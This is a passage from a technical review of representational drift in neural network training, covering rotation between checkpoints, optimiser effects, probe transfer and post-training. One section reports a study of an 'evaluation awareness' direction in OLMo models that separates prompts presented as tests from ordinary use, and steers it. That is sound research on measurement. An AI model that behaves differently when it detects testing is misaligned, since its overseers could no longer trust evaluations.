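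The axes of the parameter space matter in ordinary training too. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trained transformers less well after the space was randomly rotated.

Movement that leaves the outputs unchanged can still affect later training. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) studied changes of scale, such as doubling a query matrix and halving its key matrix. No standard optimiser, including gradient descent, trains the original and rescaled models equivalently. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a 124-million-parameter model partway through training, which changed its validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the unedited model. Such imbalances also arise during ordinary training.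 In deep layers of Pythia-410M, the sizes of the query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about six.

### How sampling noise causes drift

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov worked out how noise alone can rotate a representation. Their network has two linear layers and learns to reproduce its input, seeing one random example per step. Its loss on an example is

½|x − WUx|² + (γ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²),

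where γ is the strength of weight decay. The weights with the lowest average loss form a continuous surface, and the network can slide along it without getting better or worse.

A single example pushes the weights slightly off this surface, and the average gradient pulls them back. While the weights are off the surface, gradients from further examples also push them slightly along it. Nothing reverses these small movements along the surface, so they add up to a random walk. In the hidden layer, the walk rotates all the representations together. Moving off the surface also changes the representations' lengths and the angles between them, but those changes average out over time.

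The learning rate η has a strong effect on the speed. Each movement along the surface is proportional to η and to the size of the current departure, and the variance of the departures is itself proportional to η. The squared movement per step is therefore proportional to η² × η = η³. For inputs with n independent, normally distributed coordinates, the exact rate is

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) ÷ (16(1 − γ)),

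and the mean squared angle after t steps is 2Dt while the angle is small. Doubling the learning rate multiplies D by eight, and the typical angle after a fixed number of steps by 2.8.

With n = 3 and both η and γ at 0.1, the formula gives a typical turn of about 10 degrees after 220,000 steps. With n = 10, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, it gives about 0.1 degrees after a million steps. Sampling noise can therefore cause drift in principle but still be far too slow to explain the drift in a particular run.

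Weight decay does not resist rotation; the factor γ⁴ comes from its effect on sampling noise. Without weight decay, this network could reproduce every input exactly, and no example would then produce a gradient. Weight decay keeps the weights slightly too small, which leaves an error on each example and sustains the noise. A language model has sampling noise even without weight decay, because it can't predict every token with certainty.

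The theory also predicts that frequent inputs drift more slowly. If one input makes up half of all examples and n is large, its representation diffuses at about 46% of the rate for the others. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) extends the analysis to other linear networks and learning rules. In these networks, parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task also cause drift in the task-relevant representations, and the drift gets faster as the irrelevant parts become more varied. The rate again grows as η³, but it would grow as η² if the noise pushed the weights along the surface directly.

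Wilam tested the frequency prediction in OpenCoder, and it failed. Across 19 early checkpoints, the median rank correlation between how common a Python element was and the share of its neurons that stayed in its set was −0.07, while the theory predicts a positive value. A pilot on 30 elements had given +0.54, but the correlation disappeared with 162 elements. The test doesn't rule out noise as a cause, because the theory describes rotations in a linear network and Wilam measured which nonlinear neurons responded most.

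The weights themselves give better evidence about noise. Under optimisers like Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η per step, so if the steps were independent, t steps would move it by about η√t. Wilam measured this in one layer of OpenCoder, where η was constant at 0.0003. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late, so the steps partly cancelled, and did so more as training went on. Wilam describes this as a random walk confined to a shrinking region of equivalent solutions, but hasn't identified what confines it.

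The growth of the weights may also slow the turning, because a step of a given length turns a longer vector less. The three weight matrices that Wilam measured grew by 81% to 89% in overall size, so the same sideways step would turn them only a little over half as much at the end of training as at the start.

A change in the objective can also cause the main direction of weight movement to turn late in training. In both of Xu's runs, this direction turned fastest around step 5,000, shortly after the loss function changed.

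### Rotation between checkpoints

If a late change is mostly a common rotation, tools from an earlier checkpoint should work again once the rotation is corrected. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this by training SAEs at one checkpoint and using them to reconstruct the activations at another, before and after a Procrustes alignment. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

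| | Toy transformer | Pythia-70m, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps compared | 30,000 and 58,000 | 3,000 and 143,000 |
| Explained variance without alignment | 0.90 to 0.95 | −0.86 |
| Explained variance with alignment | 0.98 to 0.999 | 0.73 |

The toy model, which has two layers and about 104,000 parameters, learned to check and count nested brackets. It changed little between the two checkpoints, and a rotation corrected most of the change. But it may not have finished learning by step 30,000. McCann stopped each run 10,000 steps after every type of held-out accuracy first passed 99.99%, so a run still going at step 58,000 can't have passed that mark by step 30,000.

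In Pythia-70m, the SAE's explained variance on the other checkpoint was negative until McCann corrected the rotation. The correction raised it to 0.73, which removed most of the damage, but the SAE reached 0.907 on activations from its own checkpoint. Even after alignment, it left nearly three times as much variance unexplained on the other checkpoint as on its own.

The remaining gap probably comes mostly from learning, since the model still had a lot to learn at step 3,000, only 2% of the way through training. McCann also transferred SAEs between nine Pythia-70m models that had all finished training from different random seeds. Alignment brought explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99, with the best results in the middle layers. These models were therefore easier to align with each other than an early and a late checkpoint of the same model. If the checkpoints had differed only by a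 rotation, they should have aligned at least as well.

Explained variance is also a lenient test of whether individual features survived. In the toy model, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score after alignment may show only that the overall spread of the activations matches. Firing patterns are a stricter test, but McCann compared them only between seeds. In Pythia-70m, matching features had an average correlation of 0.01 to 0.08 before alignment and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so rotation explained only part of the difference.

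McCann measures the size of a rotation as ‖R − I‖, which was 16.81 between the Pythia checkpoints and would be about 32 for a random rotation. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2·trace(R) in n dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

1 − 16.81² ÷ (2 × 512) = 0.72,

which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. Stecher and colleagues found that features in Pythia-160M had a cosine close to chance between step 1,000 and the end of training. A common rotation of the size McCann found would explain only part of that. The comparison is rough, because the models and starting steps differ and the average of 0.72 covers all 512 dimensions, not only those that features use.

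The size of R can also be misleading where activations fill only a few dimensions. In the toy model, it was largest at the input embedding, at 10.4 compared with 11.3 for a random rotation. Yet the SAE still worked well there without alignment. The embedding combines nine meaningful tokens with six position values, so its activations span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. The data don't determine the rotation in the other 49, and an arbitrary rotation of those alone would have a size of about 9.9. This measure therefore can't support McCann's conclusion that the drift is concentrated at the input.

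The nine finished models provide stronger evidence that the loss does not constrain orientation, because the rotations between them were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The evidence for rotation during training is much more limited. McCann describes the Pythia result as a single data point, from one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

### Late compression after perfect accuracy

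A network can also keep changing without noise or rotation, as Mehendale and Chopra's attention-free network did. They used all the training pairs at every step, so there was no sampling noise to cause a random walk.

The network got every held-out pair right soon after its onset at about step 12,600. The effective rank of its first weight matrix stayed near its maximum of about 116 until around step 19,000, then fell to 104 by step 100,000. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value nearly doubled, from 112 to 218. The gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score barely changed after step 50,000, so the outputs had nearly settled while the weights kept growing.

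The gradient at step 20,000 was tiny, at about 0.000003, but the optimiser amplified it. Leaving out weight decay, AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately) moves each weight by

η·m ÷ (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Once √v is much smaller than ε, the update is close to (η/ε)·m. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, AdamW then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000.

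To test this explanation, Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different optimisers and values of ε. They kept the shrinkage from weight decay the same at each step. The average effective rank was 115.1 at step 20,000, and the table gives the average at step 100,000.

| Effective learning rate | AdamW | Gradient descent | Gradient descent with momentum |
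|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117.8 | 117.8 | – |
| 10,000 | 114.8 | 114.6 | – |
| 100,000 | 104.8 | 108.3 | 103.8 |
| 1,000,000 (upper bound for AdamW) | 94.7 | diverged | – |

The effective learning rate predicted the outcome much better than the type of optimiser. At the lowest rate, weight decay outweighed the growth from the gradient, so the weights shrank and the compression did not happen. In a network trained from the start, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 delayed the onset only from about step 12,700 to 13,400, but it cut the later fall in effective rank from 15% to 0.5%.

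This late compression counts as drift if behaviour is measured by accuracy, but the objective still drives it. The loss supplies the gradient, and the optimiser determines whether that gradient is strong enough to overcome weight decay. Changes after accuracy stops improving therefore aren't necessarily random. The experiment measured weights rather than activation directions, and most of the change was in the strength of directions the matrix already used.

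### Late change that destroys accuracy

Some late changes harm behaviour, so they aren't drift in the sense used here. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) studies one-layer transformers that grokked addition modulo 113 and then suddenly lost the ability. Muon trained the attention and MLP matrices, and AdamW trained the embeddings and the readout.

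Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of its update to about 1, so its steps stay nearly the same size even when the gradient becomes tiny. At the selected settings, models trained with Muon grokked at a median of step 5,400, compared with 8,300 for AdamW alone. But held-out accuracy later fell at all nine Muon settings that Janati and colleagues tried, and at four of the seven AdamW settings where models had grokked.

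In five runs, the model was saved immediately before and after the update that caused the collapse, and parts were swapped between the two versions. The old readout still worked on the new representations, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. In the most extreme run, it scored 100%, compared with 0.93% for the new readout. At selected collapsed checkpoints, a newly fitted linear readout recovered 98.2% to 100% held-out accuracy. The representations still contained the information needed for the task, but the model's own readout no longer used it correctly.

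A large average activation explains how one update could do so much damage. If μ is the average representation and ΔW is the change in the readout, the scores change by

ΔW·h = ΔW·(h − μ) + ΔW·μ.

The second term is the same for every input. By the time of the collapse, μ was more than 10,000 long, so changing one answer's weights by 0.001 in the direction of μ would shift that answer's score by more than 10 on every problem. Adding this term alone reproduced the accuracy after each collapse to within 0.33 percentage points.

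The problem had begun much earlier, with rounding errors in the loss calculation. When Janati and colleagues switched to a more accurate calculation at step 6,000, none of the five runs collapsed by step 100,000. Correcting only the gradient at the failing update did not help. All five runs still collapsed with Muon's learning rate cut tenfold, so smaller steps do not always prevent harmful late change.

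Four models with RMSNorm collapsed in a different way, even with the accurate loss calculation. Updates to the embeddings caused this collapse, and a newly fitted readout reached between 2.65% and 93.82% accuracy, so the representation itself had deteriorated in at least some of these models. A new probe would miss the first kind of collapse but could detect the second, so supporting a claim of drift also requires measuring the model's own accuracy at every checkpoint.

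### Learning-rate decay

Most training runs lower the learning rate η towards the end, which can make a representation appear to settle. In McCann's toy model, η fell to 2% of its peak. If the rate of drift per step grows as η³, it would fall to 0.0008% of its peak. Even in a random walk with steps proportional to η, it would fall to 0.04%. Although the loss would be no less flat than before, the representation would barely move, and it could start moving again if training continued at a higher learning rate.

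OpenCoder provides the closest thing to a test in a language model. Its main run used a constant learning rate, while an extra branch, trained from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, used a falling one. Wilam found that, over equal numbers of steps, the neuron sets of all 169 Python elements changed more slowly on the branch than on the main run.

But the developers also changed the mix of training data at the start of the branch, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the learning rate. Behaviour changed too: of the 23 loss curves that Wilam could compare with the main run, seven ended below their main-run minimum by more than the measurement noise. Turnover had also slowed during the main run, when the learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't be the only cause.

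Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The noise theory predicts that the neuron sets would keep changing in the first run, and that their rate of change would slow much more in the second. If it slowed equally in both, the learning rate would not be the explanation.

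## Does the objective still act on a direction that has settled?

After a direction stops turning, the objective can still hold it in place, strengthen it, or change how the rest of the network uses it. The direction's cosine similarity between checkpoints does not reveal any of these effects. In two Pythia models, the gradient of the next-token loss stayed concentrated on concepts such as part of speech long after probes could detect them.

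### What keeps a direction still

A direction may stay still for any of these reasons:

- The loss doesn't depend on it, so the gradient never touches it.
- The loss holds it in place. The gradient averages to zero at the current angle, but turns the direction back whenever noise moves it.
- The loss is changing the direction's strength, or the weights that read it, and neither change requires a turn.

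Suppose a network represents a concept with two activations, s·(cos θ, sin θ). The readout multiplies the first activation by 2, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and 4. At s = 2 and θ = 0, the output is 4. If noise turns the direction by 10 degrees, the output falls to 3.94 and the gradient turns the direction back. At s = 1 and θ = 0, the output is 2, so the gradient increases s and the readout weight but does not change θ. If the readout weight were fixed at zero, the gradient would change neither s nor θ. A plot of θ over training would look the same for all of these networks.

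With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, weight decay would shrink a weight that gets no gradient from the loss by more than 99% in 5,000 steps. If a direction in such a model keeps its strength for that long, the loss must still be acting on the weights behind it. The argument is weaker for language models, where normalisation layers can compensate for smaller weights.

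The decoder transplant in Pythia restored features' old directions and raised the loss, which shows that the final model depends on the new directions. It doesn't show whether the gradient was still acting on them at the end of training.

### Concept Energy

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It measures how much of the loss gradient falls within a concept's subspace at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The 12 concepts tested include part of speech, named entity type, and token frequency.

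For an activation vector h, the gradient g = ∂L/∂h gives the effect of a small change in each activation on the next-token loss L. Let the columns of U be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace, in a residual stream of d dimensions. The subspace's share of the squared gradient is

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² ÷ Σ‖g‖²,

where the sums run over sampled tokens. A random subspace of the same size captures k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues define

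Optimization Engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d)).

An engagement of 0 means that the concept's subspace captures as much of the squared gradient as a random one would on average, and each additional unit doubles that share. In Pythia-410M, the probe for 16 parts of speech spans 15 of 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. A share of 5.9% would give an engagement of 2.

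A probe can also do well by memorising individual words, and the directions it uses for this may attract some of the gradient too. Wang and colleagues therefore trained control probes on random labels, giving every occurrence of a word the same label. "Table" might always count as an adverb, for instance. They then calculated

Concept Energy = engagement of the real probe − engagement of the control probe.

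From step 64 onwards, the median Concept Energy for part of speech in Pythia-410M was 0.38, which means that the real probe's subspace captured about 30% more of the gradient than the control's. For token frequency, the median was 1.01, which means it captured about twice as much as the control's. Some values are too small to interpret. The median for one measure of three-token sequences was only 0.11, while chance alone gives engagement a standard deviation of about 0.21 for a probe with a single direction.

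In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of measurements across layers and checkpoints during the first 32 steps, and in 90% from step 64 onwards. In Pythia-410M, the share rose from 55% to 87%. For most of the grammatical and semantic concepts, Concept Energy peaked between about steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed positive. For token frequency, it tended to rise late in training.

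This is good evidence that the loss stays sensitive to these concepts after probes can read them, but not that the loss is still changing them, because squaring the gradient removes its sign. Suppose the gradient along a direction is +3 for half the tokens with some property and −3 for the other half. The average gradient for those tokens is zero, but the average square is 9, the same as if the gradient were +3 for every token. Concept Energy can therefore be high whether the loss is holding a concept in place, strengthening it, or producing only sampling noise along it. Averaging the signed gradient separately for each class would help distinguish a steady push from noise.

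Concept Energy is also a relative measure, so if the whole gradient shrank tenfold, every share would stay the same even though the loss had become much less sensitive to the activations. Wang and colleagues refitted the subspace at every checkpoint, so they followed whichever directions carried the concept at the time. Testing a direction that has settled would require keeping its subspace fixed and repeating the measurement at later checkpoints.

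### Engagement and probe accuracy

Wang and colleagues also asked whether engagement peaks before a concept becomes readable. They measured readability by selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control probe's, and dated it to the point where selectivity rose most steeply on a logarithmic time scale. They dated engagement to the first clear peak in Concept Energy. After averaging each date over layers, they counted the two as the same if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

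By this definition, the peak came before the steepest rise for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. The pattern is much weaker with other ways of dating engagement.

| Date of engagement | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later than readability | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
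| Half of total positive Concept Energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Using the first clear peak biases the date early, because about 45% of the layer curves in each model had more than one. Using the half-way measure biases it late, because Concept Energy often stays positive long after its first peak. So the gradient often concentrates on a concept around the time the concept becomes readable, but the evidence that it does so beforehand is modest.

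The repeated peaks are more relevant to directions that have settled. In some layers, Concept Energy fell and rose again after selectivity had levelled off, so the loss can still act on a concept whose probe score is flat. However, each model size has only one training run, and some of the later peaks may not appear in another run.

Behaviour can lag well behind both measures. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, selectivity rose fastest around step 300 and Concept Energy peaked around step 360, close enough to count as the same time. The model's accuracy on a grammar test rose fastest around step 1,400.

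### Readable before the model uses it

In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues found a similar delay in a larger model. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it scored "are" above "is". At step 512, a linear probe on the last activation identified the subject as singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the model chose the right verb only 50% of the time, which is chance. At step 2,000, both accuracies were 100%.

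The model's preference depends on the last activation h and two rows of the readout:

preference for "are" = h·(w_are − w_is).

A probe can use any direction that separates singular from plural subjects, but the model can use only the difference between these two rows. The preference can therefore change because of a change in the activation, the readout, or both. Changing the readout alone would probably not have been enough at step 512. He and colleagues applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the same activations, and even the best one performed at chance.

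A model can score 50% even when its outputs contain information about the subject. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes a case where a model always chooses the same answer, but the scores behind that choice reveal the right one. Here, the preference for "are" might be −3 for every singular subject and −1 for every plural one. The model would always choose "is" and get half the answers right, although its preference separated the two groups perfectly. To answer correctly, it would need only a shift in its scores, not a new direction. Reporting how well the preference ranks plural subjects above singular ones would distinguish this case from a readout that doesn't use the direction.

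Part of an early gap between a probe and the model's answers may also not be learned. He and colleagues tested the model on indirect object identification, with prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to". Their probe predicted whether the right name was the first or the second in the prompt. It already scored 0.928 in the untrained network, so much of the later gap wasn't learned. Probes for comparing two numbers started at 0.86 to 0.89. The verb-agreement probe started at about 0.60, close to chance, so most of that gap developed during training.

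The model still uses some information only partly at the end of training. For prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1B rose from 56% in the untrained network to 100% at step 512, but the fully trained model chose the right verb only 79% of the time.

The timing also depends on the optimiser. He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models with the same starting weights, data and loss, changing only the readout's learning rate. They compared a probe for how common the next token is with the model's own predictions. The gap between them closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. After 270 million tokens, the fastest model's loss was 2.08 nats below the slowest's, but the models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Each setting was run only once. The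 readout held about 42% of the parameters, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

These delays resemble the one in grokking networks, where a refitted readout could generalise before the network's own readout did. In both cases, behaviour may change because the readout weights change, so the timing of a change in behaviour does not reliably show when the representation formed.

Later layers can also become more responsive to a direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that assigned tasks to several people or things and then asked for one of the assignments. When the model was wrong, they used directions from a probe to move its activation towards the right answer. This corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. Most of the increase came by step 8,000. But the probe and the layer differed between checkpoints,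 so the experiment doesn't show that the model's response to one fixed direction grew.

### Directions before and after post-training

Post-training gives a model a new objective after pretraining, so we can use it to test whether the new objective moves a direction that was already there. The evidence comes from language models much larger than those that grok arithmetic. It shows how far directions can move, but not how a change of objective would affect a small transformer.

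Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked a direction that separates prompts presented as tests from prompts presented as ordinary use. They computed it as the difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts in OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They compared the base model with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after direct preference optimisation (training on preferred and rejected answers), and after further training for reasoning.

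| | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, base model and post-trained versions | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Angle | 44° | 34° |
| Cosine among the post-trained versions | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |

Almost all the turning happened between the base model and the fine-tuned one. The objective changed again at the later stages, but the direction moved by less than 4 degrees, so a new objective doesn't always turn a direction. The stages also differ in their data and amount of training, and possibly in prompt format. The direction comes from the last token of each prompt, so if the base model's prompts ended in different tokens, that alone could lower the cosine.

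Steering effects kept changing while the direction stayed stable. Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations and had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly the output showed awareness of being tested. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew at each training stage and reached about 0.7 points. In the 32B model, it was highest in the base version, lower after fine-tuning and preference training, and rose again after reasoning training. All the 32B effects were smaller than any of the 7B effects, so the dip could easily be due to chance.

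The 7B result is the clearest example here of a settled direction whose influence on behaviour still changes. The objective may not have acted on the direction itself, since the change could have happened anywhere in the later layers, or in how readily the model comments on its situation at all.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a larger turn in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller language model. Nabi compared a direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones in this model and in a public version trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. Averaged over 28 layers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. Directions from linear probes gave almost the same average, 0.445. Newly fitted probes still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly.

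However, the whole representation had changed. In the last layer, a prompt's activation vectors before and after reinforcement learning had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49. Nabi notes that the direction's turn may therefore reflect a general change of coordinates. A classifier that used only the words in each question also separated the labels nearly as well, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

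Ravulapalli and Chadha followed one reinforcement-learning run on code through several checkpoints, which gives a better view of gradual change. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The remaining loss may be due to information becoming harder to read, but the comparison can't cleanly separate this from the effect of rotation.

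### A turn without much loss of function

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes for unsafe prompts mostly kept working after distillation despite the rotation, and also after instruction tuning. Applying the base model's probe unchanged to both kinds of model changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

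*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* shows why the ordinary cosine can be misleading here. It used a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv ÷ √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where u and v are the weights of two probes. In the earlier example of a probe that was 35 degrees off but kept 94% of the separation, the ordinary cosine is 0.82 and the weighted one is 0.94, because the weighting allows for how little the activations vary along the tilt. Across the tests, the weighted cosine explained at least 95.7% of the variation in how well probes transferred to new kinds of data, compared with at most 55.3% for the ordinary one.

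The same study found that post-training made the truth directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen models less aligned with those for other kinds of truth. If all the directions had rotated together, their alignment would not have changed, so at least some of them must have moved relative to the others.

*Represented but misread (2026)* found that post-training mainly changed how models use information about who wrote a text. Probes that read activations at the text itself transferred well between base and post-trained models. Their average loss across models was at most 0.15 in d′, which measures the separation between two classes in standard deviations. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even newly fitted probes did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts. Post-training can therefore leave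 a concept's representation largely intact at the text while changing how much of it reaches the answer.

### Controls for ordinary drift

To attribute a turn to the new objective, we also need to know how far the direction would have turned under the old one. None of the main before-and-after comparisons measured this.

| Comparison | What its controls test | Control for drift under an unchanged objective |
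|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | Whether random directions separate the prompts as well | No |
| Nabi | Whether random labels can be read, and whether activations changed overall | No |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha, reinforcement learning on code | Whether refitting the probe restores its accuracy | No |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | Whether directions for unrelated labels turn as far | No |

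The unrelated labels in the last study are the most informative of these controls. They showed that the turn wasn't specific to safety, but either a new objective or continued training on the old one could rotate the whole space.

Wang and colleagues and He and colleagues both kept the next-token objective throughout their Pythia experiments, but neither group measured how far a settled concept direction drifts in the activations. The closest figure comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who found an angle of around 20 degrees between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, though part of it may come from refitting the probes. The turns of 34 and 44 degrees in OLMo are larger, but subtracting 20 degrees from them would not give the effect of post-training, because the models, methods and amounts of training all differ.

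## When does a late measurement show drift instead of the objective?

A late difference between two training runs suggests drift if runs under the same objective differ by about as much as runs under different objectives. Few studies make both comparisons, so the suspicion that researchers mistake drift for an effect of the objective rests on an indirect argument, some steps of which are much better supported than others.

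### The argument about premature settling

The argument has four steps:

1. The objective shapes a direction early in training.
2. The direction settles before training ends.
3. Other forces, such as sampling noise and the optimiser, keep moving the representation.
4. A study compares final checkpoints and credits the whole difference to the objective.

A direction can settle and still move if the whole representation space rotates, because its position relative to the rest of the representation no longer changes by more than the measurement noise. A direction may also settle in one run and move again when someone continues training with a new objective, a fresh optimiser or a higher learning rate, any of which could be responsible for the movement.

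There is fairly good evidence that training shapes many representations early. For example, by step 1,000, long-lived features in Pythia already responded to nearly the same inputs as at the end of training. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) gave language models the same extra training on abstract data before, during or after language pretraining. Extra training beforehand led to lasting gains on question answering, training during pretraining led to smaller gains, and training afterwards led to none on average. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looked for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, suggests that early structure becomes fixed because later learning depends on it.

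But the objective doesn't necessarily determine the orientation of a direction that forms early. In modular addition, the random starting weights partly determine which frequencies a network uses, and networks trained on the same objective from different seeds mostly end up using different frequencies.

The claim that directions settle early has the weakest support. 575-lab found that the strength and cleanness of the wave patterns it tracked settled well before training ended, but it did not measure their directions. In Pythia, feature directions kept turning for much of training, and none of the neuron sets in OpenCoder settled during the main run. Anyone who uses the argument has to show that the particular direction in question settled.

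Sampling noise and the optimiser can both move a representation, though nobody has measured how much of the movement in a language model they cause. Earlier training can also leave differences that the current objective doesn't remove. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order. After 50,000 updates on this common data, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but the average CKA between their two main layers was 0.81.

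Both networks had the same final objective, so it can't explain that difference. But the experiment didn't include pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order from differently shuffled data. Such pairs might have ended up just as far apart, so we don't know how much of the difference came from task order.

None of the four before-and-after comparisons of post-training described earlier measured drift under an unchanged objective, so it is risky to credit the whole difference to the objective. Without that control, the cause could be the objective, drift, or both.

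### When the late change matters

The argument fails if the late change affects what the model does. *Represented but misread* tested this by copying activations between base and post-trained models. From the middle of the network onwards, copying the activations at positions after a text transferred the change in how the model judged the text's authorship, so post-training had changed something the model used.

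Changes late in pretraining can matter too. Ravulapalli and Chadha steered Pythia-1.4B towards whichever answer a probe had decoded from its activations. At step 8,000 this lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Part of the improvement may come from better probe predictions, and the probe's layer also changed between checkpoints. Either way, a researcher who dismissed everything after step 8,000 as drift would have missed a large change in how steering affected accuracy.

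The argument also fails if the objective still acts on the direction, as the Concept Energy results suggest it often does. Removing part of the loss can test this. *Forking* (2026), which studied overfitting in models trained repeatedly on the same text, took a checkpoint and continued training without the loss on selected contexts. The overfitting gap for those contexts largely stopped growing, but it kept growing for other contexts in the same model and in a copy that trained normally. The loss on the selected contexts was therefore causing most of the growth in their gap.

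A similar experiment could remove the loss at every position where a concept matters for predicting the next token. If the concept's direction moved just as much without that loss, the loss at those positions probably did not cause the movement. The test would be imperfect because the model could still learn about the concept from positions the researcher missed.

### Using an old probe on a later checkpoint

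An old probe can fail on a later checkpoint even if the model has lost no information. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes for models still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Dingeto then fitted an affine map between the activations at the two checkpoints, using the same inputs but no labels. With this map, the old probes recovered their performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there.

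A rotation recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. The rest required changes that no rotation can make, such as stretching some directions more than others. So if a rotation fails to restore a probe, the information may still be present.

A more flexible map may make an old probe work again even if the concept's direction really moved within the representation. It is best to refit the probe before aligning the spaces, so that the scores can be compared.

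In an invented example, a probe is 95% accurate at the checkpoint it was trained on. At a later checkpoint it scores 60%, or 85% after a common rotation is applied. A new probe trained at the later checkpoint scores 94%, so almost all the information is still readable. The rotation accounts for 25 points of the old probe's drop in accuracy, and changes that a rotation can't undo account for another 9.

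A probe can also fail when the activations shift without rotating. If every activation shifts by the same vector, every score shifts by the same amount, so the probe still ranks the examples in the same order. However, its old threshold may now put most of them in one class. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites work on compressed models in which centring the new activations removed most of the loss in detection at a fixed threshold. A ranking measure such as AUROC would not fall in this case, so it is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

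Which alignment works better can also depend on the probe. In the same study, a rotation gave better-calibrated scores than a more flexible linear map in six of seven model pairs at one regularisation setting, but in only two of seven when the setting was chosen separately. These comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason to report more than one alignment.

### Reading a saturated score as no change

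Accuracy can hide changes near zero as well as near 100%. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* perturbed the training of one-layer transformers on modular addition and measured held-out performance 500 steps later. At that point, 61% of the checkpoints had an accuracy below 1% and another 14% were above 99%. Comparing accuracies would have given a difference of zero for most pairs, so the study used the difference in log loss:

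D = log₁₀(loss with the perturbation) − log₁₀(loss without it).

A value of 0.3 means that the perturbation roughly doubled the loss, whether accuracy was near zero or near 100%.

Counting changed answers can reveal a difference that an average score misses, even when the score is far from its minimum or maximum. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to a copy of a language model's weights, then continued training both the original and the changed copy. Both later scored 56.0% on 200 multiple-choice questions, but they gave different answers to 28 of them.

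Ablation and steering can also show whether a direction's influence on behaviour has changed. Steering strength, like the noise in the fragility tests, has to scale with the activations.

### Comparing objectives without a baseline

If two runs differ in both objective and data order, either could explain a difference in their measurements. Repeating each objective with several data orders controls for this.

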